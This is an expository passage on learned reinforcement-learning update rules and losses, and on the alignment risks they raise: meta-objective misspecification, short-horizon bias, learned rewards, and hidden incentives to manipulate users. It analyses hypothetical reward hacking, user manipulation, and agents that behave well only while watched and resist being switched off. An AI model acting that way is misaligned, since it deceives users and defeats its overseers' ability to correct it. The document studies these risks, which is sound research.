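*Evolved Policy Gradients* (EPG) replaces the loss. Its network receives the agent's last 512 or 1,024 steps, including the states, the actions, markers for the end of an episode and the current policy's output. It compresses this history into 32 numbers and combines them with each recent step to produce that step's loss. The agent then follows ordinary gradient descent,

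$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \delta\, \nabla_\theta L_\eta(\pi_\theta, \tau),$$

where $\delta$ is the step size and $\eta$ stands for the weights of the loss network. The network also has a small memory, which gradient descent updates along with the policy. The loss can store information there by producing a gradient that changes the memory's contents.

In most of the experiments, the loss network did not take the reward as an input. The outer loop used rewards to score trained agents, but the finished loss trained new agents without them. In one task, a simulated hopping robot had to move forward under varying gravity, friction and body proportions. Since forward was always the right direction, the search could build the goal into the weights of the loss. The researchers added the reward as an input only where an agent had no other way to identify its task, such as when some hoppers had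 to go forward and others backward.

A random loss is a poor starting point for a search, so the researchers mixed in PPO's loss for the first 500 of 5,000 rounds, with a weight that fell steadily from 1 to 0. The finished loss still somewhat resembled PPO's, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 between the two gradients. Agents trained with it learned faster than PPO agents and reached higher returns, though the comparison used small batches, with which PPO struggles. They also explored more. Hoppers tried both directions before settling on one, while PPO agents usually stagnated. A loss discovered only with targets to a simulated ant's right could train new ants to reach targets on the left. However, a loss discovered with lifetimes of 128 updates made hoppers collapse when they trained for much longer than that. Starting some discovery lifetimes from partly trained policies fixed this.

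"Evolved Policy Gradients" presents reward-free training as an advantage for robots that learn in simulation and then work where reward is hard to measure. But it also makes oversight harder. If the developers later find that they chose the wrong reward, changing it has no effect on agents trained with the finished loss, so they have to rerun the process that discovered the loss.

### Training a loss through a critic

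EPG's outer loop had to train complete agents to compare losses. Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives*, avoided this with MetaGenRL, which uses a critic, a network $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Hand-designed methods such as DDPG use the critic's gradient to improve the policy directly. MetaGenRL uses it to improve the loss that trains the policy.

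The loss is an LSTM that runs backward through an episode, as in LPG. At each step it receives the reward, the action taken, the action the current policy would take, the time, and the critic's value estimates for the current and next states. It has about 15,000 weights, compared with 384,000 in an agent's policy and critic. Training repeats three steps. A hand-designed update improves the critic, the policy takes one gradient step on the learned loss, and the critic then judges the updated policy's actions. The derivative of that judgment indicates how to change the loss:

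$$\nabla_\eta\, Q\big(s, \pi_{\theta'}(s)\big), \qquad \theta' = \theta - \nabla_\theta L_\eta$$

Suppose a policy always outputs the number $\theta$, which starts at 0, and the loss is $L = \eta\theta$ with $\eta = -0.1$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ is $-0.1$, so a gradient step with a learning rate of 1 moves the policy to $\theta' = 0.1$. If the critic's estimate is $Q(a) = -(a-1)^2$, its slope there is 1.8. Raising $\eta$ lowers $\theta'$ by the same amount, so the derivative of the critic's estimate with respect to $\eta$ is $-1.8$. The outer loop therefore lowers $\eta$, and the next policy step goes further toward the best action, 1. The outer loop measures success only by the critic's estimate, so if the critic wrongly placed the best action at $-1$, the derivative would be $+2.2$ and the outer loop would change the loss to push agents the wrong way.

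MetaGenRL needs far less experience than EPG. It succeeded with twenty agents taking 600,000 steps each, whereas EPG failed on the same tasks after a billion steps. Kirsch and colleagues discovered a loss on a moon lander and a simulated cheetah, then used it to train new agents on the hopper, which was not in the discovery set. These agents reached an average return of 2,363, compared with 1,894 for PPO and 2,718 for DDPG with later refinements. On the cheetah, which was in the discovery set, agents trained with the loss reached 2,552, compared with 8,315 for DDPG. To prevent the loss from imitating DDPG, Kirsch and colleagues had given it the critic's values as constants, so no gradient passed through them. When they removed these values, new agents made no meaningful progress.

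Kirsch and colleagues also compared their learned loss with two narrower methods. A learned optimizer only modifies the gradient of a fixed loss, while a learned reward normally leaves the method of computing the gradient fixed. A learned loss can change both what the agent optimizes and how. They expected future losses to receive more information, such as observations of the environment, and called for methods of analyzing what such losses do.

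### An optimizer for the difficulties of reinforcement learning

Goldie, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?*, kept PPO's loss and learned the optimizer. Their system, OPEN, applies the same small recurrent network to each of the agent's parameters separately. According to a later comparison of discovery methods by Goldie and colleagues, the network's standard inputs are the parameter's value, its gradient, and six momenta (running averages of past gradients over different timescales). The other inputs address specific difficulties.

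One difficulty is that the training data are non-stationary. They change with the agent's behaviour as it improves, so an update that suits the start of training may not suit the end. OPEN therefore takes the fraction of training completed as an input. It also takes the fraction of updates completed on the current batch, because PPO makes several passes over each batch before collecting new data.

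Another problem is plasticity loss, in which a network gradually loses the ability to learn new things. Some neurons go dormant and rarely recover. OPEN measures a neuron's dormancy by dividing its average activity by the average for its layer, so a typical neuron scores 1 and a silent one scores 0. OPEN also takes the depth of each parameter's layer as input, because earlier remedies for plasticity loss had worked by resetting layers near the output.

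Exploration is the third, and OPEN handles it through its output instead of an input. For parameter $i$, the network produces three numbers, $m_i$, $e_i$ and $\delta_i$, which give the update

$$\hat{u}_i = \alpha_1 m_i \exp(\alpha_2 e_i) + \alpha_3 \delta_i \epsilon,$$

where the $\alpha$ are small constants and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The exponential lets updates vary over many orders of magnitude. The noise term applies only to the policy, and its size depends on the inputs, so OPEN can learn when to explore. Because this noise stays in the parameters, it can also revive dormant neurons that receive no gradient. Finally, OPEN subtracts the average update from all of them, which keeps the parameters from growing out of control, and subtracts the result from the parameters.

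The outer loop used evolution strategies and rewarded only final return, not low dormancy, yet removing dormancy as an input sharply reduced returns and left more neurons dormant. Trained on one environment at a time, OPEN clearly beat every other optimizer in three of five. Trained on four small Atari-like games together, it was the only learned optimizer to beat Adam overall. The overall score divided each game's return by Adam's, which gave more weight to games where Adam did badly, and OPEN accordingly concentrated on two of the four. An optimizer discovered on grid worlds did almost as well in Craftax-Classic, a version of Crafter it had never trained on, as Adam tuned on that game.

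A learned optimizer can lead an agent away from the behavior its loss gradient favors, and in larger versions of a test called Deep Sea, this helped agents earn the specified reward. Going right every time earns a large reward, but each step to the right incurs a small penalty, so PPO's gradient initially points toward going left. Goldie and colleagues gave the policy and value networks separate updates in their learned optimizer, OPEN, and found that learned noise helped agents find the reward in the larger versions. The noise grew with the size of the task even though OPEN did not receive the size as an input. In small versions, the noise slightly lowered returns, perhaps because agents kept exploring after they had found the best policy.

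### Complete rules written by a language model

A language model can propose changes that a fixed neural network design would rule out. Sygkounas and colleagues represented each candidate algorithm as a Python class. The class has a central function that computes a loss, and it can create extra networks, such as a model of the environment. All candidates used the same policy network and optimizer. In the prompt, the researchers told the language model to invent a new algorithm, banned most familiar approaches, and allowed the algorithm to reinterpret the reward.

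For each new candidate, there was a 65% chance that the language model rewrote one major mechanism of an existing rule, guided by that rule's training measurements and error messages. Otherwise it combined two existing rules, which the search chose for high scores and for differences in their code. A candidate's score in each environment was the highest return it reached at any point in training, averaged over runs. The search then rescaled these scores and averaged them across environments. The best rules scored 0.65 to 0.69 out of 1 when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the candidates, and 0.37 to 0.47 when Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus wrote them.

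Both winning rules learn a model of the environment and plan with it. One, CG-FPD, simulates many short action sequences and scores them. It refines them with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples new sequences near the highest-scoring ones, then trains the policy to imitate the first action of the best sequences. The opening prompt had banned cross-entropy methods and imitation learning. But the prompt for rewriting a mechanism did not repeat these bans, and the score did not penalize breaking them.

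The other rule, DF-CWP-CP, adjusts the policy to improve imagined outcomes directly. It adds a term for controllability, which measures how strongly the agent's actions affect the predicted score. Both rules also favor imagined futures in which the episode continues. This makes sense for balancing a pole, where the episode ends when the pole falls. In MountainCar and Acrobot, however, the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, and the reward is −1 for every step before that. The rules thus give agents a preference that these two tasks' rewards contradict. The preference did not stop agents from learning, though the results were uneven:

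| Task | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP | PPO | Best other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −106 | −109 | −128 | −134 (A2C) |
| Acrobot | −91 | −79 | −64 | −62 (DQN) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,408 | 2,104 | 1,579 | 4,989 (SAC) |
| Walker2d, not used in the search | 1,604 | 1,298 | 3,163 | 4,595 (SAC) |
| Swimmer, not used in the search | 248 | 220 | 95 | 88 (SAC) |

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard hand-designed algorithm for continuous control. The table gives the best point of each training run, and Sygkounas and colleagues had tuned the evolved rules' internal constants after the search. Agents often reached a high return and then lost it. The search did not penalize this, because it scored rules only by their peak return.

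### Editing algorithms that already work

*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) started from working implementations of SAC, PPO and DQN. A language model could edit up to five functions, which determine how the algorithm processes observations, what value the critic should predict, how it penalizes errors in that prediction, how it improves the policy, and how it processes rewards and adds exploration bonuses. The search first changed one function at a time, then allowed joint changes. To save computation, it tested every candidate for 50,000 steps and gave only the most promising ones longer tests, ending with three full runs of 1 million steps for five finalists. This cut the computing time for evaluating 230 candidates from an estimated 1,330 GPU-hours to about 87. But it also discarded rules that start slowly, and short windows bias meta-gradients in the same way.

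Returns improved on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with median gains of 40% for SAC, 84% for PPO and 32% for DQN. But when the search began with stronger open-source versions of SAC, the median gain on nine tasks fell to 2.6%. The largest reported gain, a factor of 363 on a robot pushing task, was over a baseline that had learned almost nothing, and its standard deviation across three runs was larger than its mean. On a similar task, one run of the evolved program returned 2,887 and the other two about 3 and 4.

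The most common discovery was a loss that limits the influence of large errors. It appeared in 16 of 17 SAC winners, all five PPO winners and three of four DQN winners, and it is easier to trust because separate searches kept finding it. Standard critics minimize the squared prediction error, so an error of 10 pushes on the parameters ten times as hard as an error of 1. Reading the code also helped explain failures. The winner for a simulated ant had improved returns by only 1.4%, and Li and colleagues saw that the search had left three of its five functions unchanged. Another winner, discovered on a walking robot, contained fixed step counts and improved performance on only two of eight other tasks, while three programs without this flaw improved it on six or seven.

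### Rules for training language models

Researchers have also begun using search to rewrite the rules that train language models. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from GRPO, a widely used rule that needs no value function. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight answers is correct and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the correct answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4.

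Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed 63 variants and wrote an analysis of each result. The best variant raised a small mathematics model's weighted score on six sets of problems from 47.8 to 52.5. About 3.3 points of the gain came from one competition, AIME 2025, where the model solved 13 of 30 problems instead of 8 when given 32 attempts at each. The search used the weighted score to choose among variants, so some of the improvement may be luck.

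The explanations that came with the code also need checking. One step on the way to the best variant replaced the standard deviation with an "analytic" one, $\sqrt{\overline{R^2} - \bar{R}^2}$, supposedly to give rare successes more weight. This is algebraically the same standard deviation that GRPO already used, apart from small constants that prevent division by zero. The resulting variant differed from its immediate parent, which had scaled rewards across the whole batch. But its advantage over GRPO, 50.9 against 47.8, must come from other changes, such as a stricter penalty for badly formatted answers, or from chance. Xia and colleagues caution that several changes happened together and that the explanations are hypotheses.

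A later step fixed a problem with how badly formatted answers affected the advantage. Suppose a badly formatted answer earns −1 and a well-formatted wrong answer earns 0. In a group with four of each, the mean is −0.5, so the well-formatted wrong answers have a positive advantage and training reinforces them. The best variant avoids this by computing its statistics from well-formatted answers only. It also divides the negative advantage of a wrong answer by the answer's relative length, so each word of a wrong answer twice as long as average receives half the usual penalty. Whether this encourages long wrong answers depends on how the rest of the training code averages over words. The score used in the search did not measure length, so it would not have revealed such an effect.

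In a separate test, Xia and colleagues told the search in plain language to favor shorter answers without losing accuracy. Six of ten variants shortened answers, and the best cut average length by 29% while scoring 51.7. Another variant meant to shorten answers made them a third longer and scored 27.8. *LLMZero* (2026) takes a narrower approach, in which language-model agents adjust the training configuration during training but don't write new rules. Like the search by Sygkounas and colleagues, it keeps the best score from any point in a run.

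### What each kind of rule can change

Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO), one of the rules Goldie and colleagues compared, leaves even less to learning than OPEN does. It replaces only the part of PPO's loss that discourages large policy changes.

| Kind of rule | What is learned | Inputs | What it can change | What people still fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPG, DiscoRL | targets for policy and predictions | rewards, policy and prediction outputs; more in DiscoRL | what the agent predicts and which actions it favors | distance measure, optimizer; value function in DiscoRL |
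| EPG | whole loss | states, actions, policy output; reward only if needed | the goal itself | optimizer, policy network |
| MetaGenRL | policy loss | rewards, actions, time, value estimates | how rewards count and how the policy improves | critic and its training, optimizer |
| LPO | limit on policy changes | policy ratio, advantage | how far each update goes | advantage estimates, optimizer |
| OPEN | optimizer | parameters, gradients, momenta, dormancy, depth, progress | size, direction and noise of updates | PPO's loss |
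| New programs (Sygkounas and colleagues) | loss and extra networks | all experience | the goal, planning, use of rewards | policy network, optimizer |
| Edited programs (RLDiscover, the GRPO variants) | selected functions | whatever those functions receive | targets, losses, advantages; reward processing in RLDiscover | the rest of the algorithm |

Suppose a developer takes a finished rule and reverses the sign of every reward. PPO's advantages change sign, so at the start of an update its policy gradient reverses, apart from any bonus for randomness. OPEN receives the reversed gradient, so its agents will normally learn the reversed task. EPG's reward-free loss produces the same updates as before, so its agents keep learning the old task. MetaGenRL's loss receives the new rewards, but its weights determine how it uses them.

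OPEN never receives a state, an action or a reward. It cannot favour one of two behaviours that produce the same gradients in the same network, so it cannot directly encode a goal such as hopping forward. When several policies earn similar returns, it can still influence which one an agent learns by controlling how much the agent explores and when each layer stops changing. Update rules written as programs have no such limit unless people restrict what the code can access. RLDiscover allows edits to reward processing, so Li and colleagues also read every winning program to check for reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task.

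## What the meta-objective specifies and what it leaves out

Reward hacking is possible because an agent can score well without doing the task the score is meant to measure. An ordinary reinforcement learning project has one such score, the reward, while a project that learns its update rule also has a meta-objective and a learned rule that nobody wrote. That leaves four things to distinguish: what the designers want, the reward, the meta-objective, and what the learned rule reinforces when it trains an agent.

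Designers often can't write down what they want. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, attribute this partly to users having only an implicit understanding of the task. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, mentions the boat in the video game CoastRunners. Its designers wanted it to follow the race course, but it collected points by spinning in circles while on fire. The poorly chosen reward was enough to cause this behavior, even without a learned update rule.

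A meta-objective computed only from reward can still favor an update rule with a lower average return. When Jackson and colleagues searched for a rule across many tasks, they ran two versions of it on the same task and recorded only which one scored higher. This gives equal weight to tasks with very different scores, and it made the search more stable. But suppose version A earns 11 points against B's 10 on nine tasks out of ten, and −100 against 10 on the last. A's average return is −0.1 and B's is 10, but the search moves toward A because A wins nine of the ten comparisons.

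The rule, in turn, can reinforce something that the meta-objective does not ask for. The evolved planning rule CG-FPD, for example, won its search despite a preference for long episodes that MountainCar's reward penalizes. (What the trained agent ends up pursuing may differ yet again, which is the problem of goal misgeneralization.)

### The case for a second specification problem

The argument that learning the rule makes alignment harder runs as follows:

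1. A reward function captures what its designers want only approximately.
2. People who write an update rule by hand choose how it departs from the reward, and others can read those departures in its formula.
3. An outer loop chooses the rule by its meta-objective, which covers particular environments, a particular length of training and a particular way of adding up scores.
4. Rules that do equally well on the meta-objective can reinforce different behaviour outside those conditions.
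5. So a developer who learns the rule has to get the meta-objective right as well as the reward, and then has to find out which of the high-scoring rules the search returned.

The conclusion would hold even if the reward were perfect. It depends mainly on the claim that rules that score equally well in meta-training can behave differently elsewhere. For example, the reward-free loss in Evolved Policy Gradients can match a loss that takes the reward as input until the reward changes. The claim about readable formulas is weaker. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that automating the design of a learning process reduces people's knowledge of it, but people also chose PPO's clipping range by trial and comparison.

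Hand-written rules also optimize a proxy, since they use discounts and imperfect value estimates. An outer loop evaluates candidate rules by the return that trained agents actually earn, so a learned rule may track return better than a hand-written one. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. In one of its grid worlds, an agent has to fetch a key before it can open any of three boxes. Agents trained on the task's own reward never learned to open a box, while agents trained on a learned substitute reward explored almost optimally and earned far more of the original reward.

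This reply is right about return, and it should dispel the idea that hand-written rules are faithful to the reward, but it doesn't answer the argument. A discount of 0.99 departs from the reward in the same known way in every environment, whereas developers know how a learned rule departs from it only where they have measured. The meta-objective determines where they measure, and one of its most important settings is how long to wait before scoring.

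### Scoring a rule too early

An outer loop that scores a rule after a few updates favors small, cautious steps that do worse over a full lifetime. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, gave the effect its name and explained it with a simple model. The loss is a bowl that is steep in some directions and shallow in others, and each update sees the bottom of the bowl in a slightly wrong place:

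$$\hat{L}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i\,(\theta_i - c_i)^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$, and $c_i$ is a random number with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_i^2$, drawn anew for each update.

Two directions are enough to see the problem. Let the steep one have $h_1 = 1$ and $\sigma_1^2 = 1$, and let the shallow one have $h_2 = 0.01$ and, to keep the sums short, no noise. Training starts at $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 20$. Leaving out the constant that noise adds to every score, the loss is $0.5 + 2 = 2.5$. Writing $m$ for the expected value of $\theta_1^2$, an update with step size $\alpha$ gives

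$$m \leftarrow (1-\alpha)^2\, m + \alpha^2, \qquad \theta_2 \leftarrow (1 - 0.01\alpha)\,\theta_2.$$

The lone $\alpha^2$ is the noise that the step lets in. After one update the expected loss is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-\alpha)^2 + \alpha^2\right] + 2\,(1-0.01\alpha)^2,$$

which is lowest at $\alpha = 0.52$. A step of size 1 would wipe out the old error in the steep direction but replace it with noise of the same size.

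The greedy schedule always picks the step size that gives the lowest expected loss after the next update. The bold schedule instead takes 90 steps of size 1, then ten steps of size 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/11.

| Updates so far | Loss, greedy schedule | Loss, bold schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.23 | 2.46 |
| 5 | 2.02 | 2.31 |
| 90 | 1.71 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.68 | 0.36 |

The greedy schedule cuts its step size below 0.1 by the 17th update, because small steps reduce the noise in the steep direction, which lowers the loss immediately. It then makes slow progress along the shallow direction, where most of the loss is. The bold schedule makes progress along the shallow direction first and removes the noise at the end. Its loss is higher than the greedy schedule's for 17 updates, so a search that compared the two after five updates, the length of LPG's window, would wrongly choose the greedy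 schedule.

Wu and colleagues ran a version with 1,000 directions for 250 updates. The greedy schedule ended at a loss of 63.86, the best fixed settings reached 42.19, and a schedule optimized for the final loss reached 4.25. The bias occurs only with both noise and uneven curvature. Without noise, or with the same curvature and noise in every direction, the greedy schedule is the best.

The effect was larger in real networks. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, Wu and colleagues optimized the step-size schedule for results after 100 updates, then trained the network for 20,000. The final training loss was over a thousand times higher than with a schedule optimized for all 20,000, though the gap in classification errors was smaller. Removing the noise from the lookahead didn't help. When an outer loop optimized for results five updates ahead on a single batch of data,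 it set step sizes so large that training became unstable.

In some early explorations, outer loops that optimized poorly got stuck at settings that happened to work well. A better outer loop would have found the settings the meta-objective favored and made training worse. This matters for alignment because developers will keep improving their search methods, and when the meta-objective is flawed, a better search can move the update rule further from what they want.

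These experiments concern ordinary network training, not reinforcement learning, and they adjust only the step size and momentum. Wu and colleagues argue that complete learned algorithms face the same risk, since an algorithm can contain a schedule without an explicit setting for one. For example, Adagrad, a hand-designed optimizer, shrinks its steps over time because it accumulates past squared gradients. LPG's training procedure avoided part of the problem by choosing each agent's learning rate according to final returns. However, the size of LPG's policy signal $\hat{\pi}$, which also scales the updates, still came from five-update windows.

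### Rules that know how much training remains

The bold schedule works only because it uses information about when to stop being bold. The time-aware version of LPG that Jackson and colleagues found by scoring whole lifetimes has the same information.

On held-out grid worlds, the new rule reached a higher final return than LPG at every training length. In a task with sparse rewards, it reached its best performance in an eighth of the steps LPG needed. Agents with long lifetimes kept their policies random for longer and usually performed worse at any given step than agents with short lifetimes, but they overtook them later. Adding an ordinary learning-rate schedule to LPG made almost no difference, so the gain came from changing what the rule does over time and not merely from taking smaller steps.

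Jackson and colleagues also extended LPO, the learned replacement for PPO's limit on policy changes. They discovered the new version on a single game, a miniature Space Invaders, and it significantly outperformed both LPO and PPO on a wide range of other small games and simulated robots. Because LPO has two main inputs, the policy ratio and the advantage, they could plot the learned rule. Early in training, the rule is optimistic. It places no limit on raising the probability of a good action, and if the probability of a bad action has already fallen a long way, it pushes it back up. At the end of training, it holds back increases for good actions and lets the probability of bad ones fall freely.

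Scoring only the final return thus corrects the short-horizon bias, but it gives no weight to anything that happens earlier in training. That is harmless in a simulator. It would be a poor way to score a rule for a robot that learns among people, where mistakes during training are real accidents. A developer who stops such a run halfway also gets an agent from the rule's exploratory phase, which the meta-objective never scored.

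### When the best reward is not the designer's own

The outer loop can also learn the reward itself. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, set out the theory with evolution as the model. An animal's reproductive success is one thing, and the pleasures and pains that guide its learning are another. In their formulation, a fitness function $F$ scores the whole history $h$ of an agent's life. The optimal reward is the one that leads a given agent to the highest expected fitness:

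$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in R}\ \mathbb{E}_{E}\, \mathbb{E}_{h}\left[F(h) \mid r, E\right]$$

The outer expectation is over the environments $E$ the agent might be placed in, and $R$ is the set of candidate rewards. The agent learns from $r$ and never sees $F$, and the definition doesn't require $r$ to resemble $F$.

In their first experiment, an agent lives in a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every time step on which it isn't hungry. Water adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each assigning a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and let agents learn for 75,000 steps. The best reward was this one:

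| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is nearly always hungry, so the top row matters most, and it includes a small penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best purely food-based one had such a penalty. Its size mattered, because agents that were rewarded too much for not being thirsty stayed near the water and didn't eat enough.

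A second experiment put food inside boxes that the agent had to open, and in one version the food was missing for the first half of the agent's life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions rewarded opening boxes for its own sake. Agents spent 10,000 steps opening empty boxes and could eat as soon as food appeared. This looks like play, and Singh and colleagues compare it to intrinsic motivation in animals. However, the same reward function would have kept the agents opening boxes even if food had never appeared.

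These extras help because real agents learn slowly and from limited experience. An agent that could instantly work out the best policy for any reward would gain nothing from them. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) describes the task as designing effective reward for bounded agents. A reward can therefore be optimal for one learner and misleading for a stronger one, since it makes up for weaknesses that the stronger learner doesn't have.

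Singh and colleagues searched for a reward function by trying every candidate. Zheng and colleagues instead used meta-gradients to learn a much richer reward, computed by a recurrent neural network that processes the agent's whole history and outputs one number per step. Agents trained only on this learned reward, while the meta-objective was the task's original reward summed over the agent's entire lifetime. Zheng and colleagues cut off the meta-gradient after a few updates and trained a second network to estimate the reward from the rest of the lifetime.

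The learned rewards captured sophisticated knowledge about exploration. In a set of rooms with an invisible goal, the reward drew agents toward places they had not visited, then stopped encouraging exploration once they had found the goal. In a world with three objects, object A was worth anything from −1 to 1, C between 0 and 0.5, and B never more than 0. The learned reward encouraged agents to try A and C and avoid B, then favored whichever of A and C turned out better. This worked less well when Zheng and colleagues scored single episodes instead of lifetimes, because a single-episode score counts the loss from trying a bad A but not the value of learning that it is bad. This is the same short-horizon bias, affecting exploration instead of step size.

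In one world, the values of objects A and C swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward became negative for collecting the object that was still the best. This made the agent's policy more random, so it adapted faster after the swap. Someone inspecting the learned reward in isolation would probably report a bug, because it penalized the agent for exactly what the designers' reward encouraged. The penalty served the meta-objective only because the swaps happened at regular intervals.

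Learned rewards also transferred to agents unlike those used in discovery. They still worked when Zheng and colleagues reversed the meaning of the movement commands, added diagonal moves, or switched to a different learning algorithm. Two methods that transfer a trained policy performed badly with reversed commands, although one of them did better than the learned reward when nothing changed. Zheng and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a reward captures what to do and a policy captures how to do it. This transfer could help or harm alignment, since a mistaken goal in a learned reward would transfer to more capable agents as readily as a good one.

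### Letting users' feedback choose the reward

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose a similar arrangement for far more powerful agents. Silver also worked on LPG and on the learned rewards of Zheng and colleagues. He and Sutton expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience over months or years, with rewards based on measurable facts about the world instead of human judgments of each action. Because a single fixed measure would make such an agent hard to direct, they suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with its user and environment and outputs the reward. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken.

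The user's satisfaction then adjusts this network. Silver and Sutton describe this as a two-level optimization, with user feedback as the goal at the top and measured signals at the bottom. In a footnote, they also describe human feedback as the agent's overall objective, which the agent maximizes by constructing an intrinsic reward. This second description is close to the optimal reward problem, with feedback in the role of fitness.

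They argue that this could make agents safer. If an agent told to make paperclips began to cause concern, the feedback would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody exploits them, but add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

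Byrnes thinks the plan would fail. Byrnes first takes each candidate reward separately and asks what a very capable agent would do to maximize it. The agent could raise the step count on a fitness tracker by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker, improve a Spanish exam result by bribing the examiner, or get better feedback from the user by forcing or manipulating the user into giving it. Byrnes then turns to the upper level. The proposal is only a sketch, but Byrnes tentatively reads it as a small learning system that sets the weights on perhaps a hundred signals. Byrnes calls this space of options "a 100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that choosing well among the weights doesn't help if every setting is dangerous.

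Developers already correct rewards by watching an agent, switching it off and trying again. Byrnes agrees that this works today but argues that it stops working once an agent can plan well enough to treat the correction as an obstacle. Such an agent would behave well while its developers were watching and would try to stop them from switching it off. Rewarding only short-term results might reduce the danger, but it would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

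The logic is sound, because no selection process can do better than the best option available to it. But Silver and Sutton can dispute that all the options are bad. Byrnes supports that claim with examples, not a proof, and the examples assume a very capable agent intent on maximizing its reward. A neural network that takes every interaction as input can also express far more reward functions than a weighted sum of a hundred signals, so one of them might be safe. Even then, the feedback would have to distinguish it from rewards that merely produce satisfied users, and the proposal gives no method for that. Byrnes does expect that a good reward function exists, and *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) calls for research to find one or to learn that there is none.

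Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, and Byrnes answered there. Sutton's public talks address the wider question of whether to worry about AI at all. At a conference in Shanghai that September, he called fear of AI exaggerated and said that people who benefit from the fear stoke it, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). In 2023 he argued that granting autonomy to advanced AI agents may be desirable and even necessary, according to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* Neither position bears on whether user feedback can select a safe reward.

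### From learned rewards to learned rules

Silver, Sutton and Byrnes are arguing about learned rewards, and most learned update rules don't change the reward. The distinction between learned rewards and learned update rules is not sharp, however. Zheng and colleagues count their learned reward as a kind of learned update rule because its meta-parameters change how the agent updates. The loss in Evolved Policy Gradients can also replace the reward. Byrnes's objection applies directly to rules like these. If the search space contains no loss that is safe for a capable agent to minimize, a better search won't find one.

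LPG and DiscoRL take their reward from the environment, so their outer loops select among ways of pursuing a goal that someone has already set. Byrnes's examples give no reason to think every such rule is unsafe. An agent that maximizes its score in Sokoban is harmless however it learned to do so. When the reward is dangerous to maximize, though, selection makes matters worse, because a rule that pursued the reward only weakly might be safer but would score lower, and the outer loop would discard it.

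The safety benefit that Silver and Sutton hope for is harder to carry over to DiscoRL. It depends on an upper level that keeps running while the agent works, so that users' complaints can change what the agent learns next. DiscoRL's meta-parameters stay frozen during use, so a user who dislikes what the rule reinforces can change the reward or the environment but not the rule. A developer could keep the outer loop running and score it on users' reactions, but this might expose a hidden incentive to influence the users.

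## How an outer loop can expose hidden incentives

A system that recommends news articles can get better at predicting clicks in two ways. It can learn more about its users, or it can change who they are and what they like, for instance by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict. Developers normally want only the first. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed that adding an outer loop can push a learner toward changing its users, even when the performance metric stays the same.

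Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behavior. This change can be good. An effective collision alarm makes collisions rarer, and reinforcement learning agents are supposed to move toward better states. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists auto-induced distributional shift and goal misgeneralization as the two main alignment problems under changing data.

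Krueger and colleagues define an incentive for a behavior as present if the behavior would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behavior more often than chance, and hidden if not. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. In ordinary supervised learning, for example, fitting the test answers would improve the test score, but developers hide this incentive by keeping those answers out of training.

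Analyses of incentives usually cover only what an optimal policy would have reason to influence. *Agent Incentives* (2021), for example, works this out using diagrams of cause and effect. Whether a real learner discovers these incentives also depends on its training algorithm. Developers who can't write a reward that penalizes every way of manipulating users may rely on this by training a myopic learner, which considers only the immediate result of each action. Changing the users can only pay off later, so the incentive should stay hidden from the learner.

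### A prediction worth getting wrong

A learner may fail to pursue an incentive just because the learner is weak or unlucky. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

In the first, the learner receives no input and predicts two numbers at every step. The second number, $y_2$, has mean 0 and variance 1. The first, $y_1$, also has mean 0, but its variance is $\sigma^2$ when a hidden state $s_t$ is 1 and zero when the state is 0. With predictions $\hat{y}_1$ and $\hat{y}_2$, the expected squared error is

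$$s_t\,\sigma^2 + \hat{y}_1^2 + 1 + \hat{y}_2^2,$$

so the best predictions for the current step are always 0 and 0. However, if $\hat{y}_2$ is above 0.5, the next state is 0, and otherwise it is 1.

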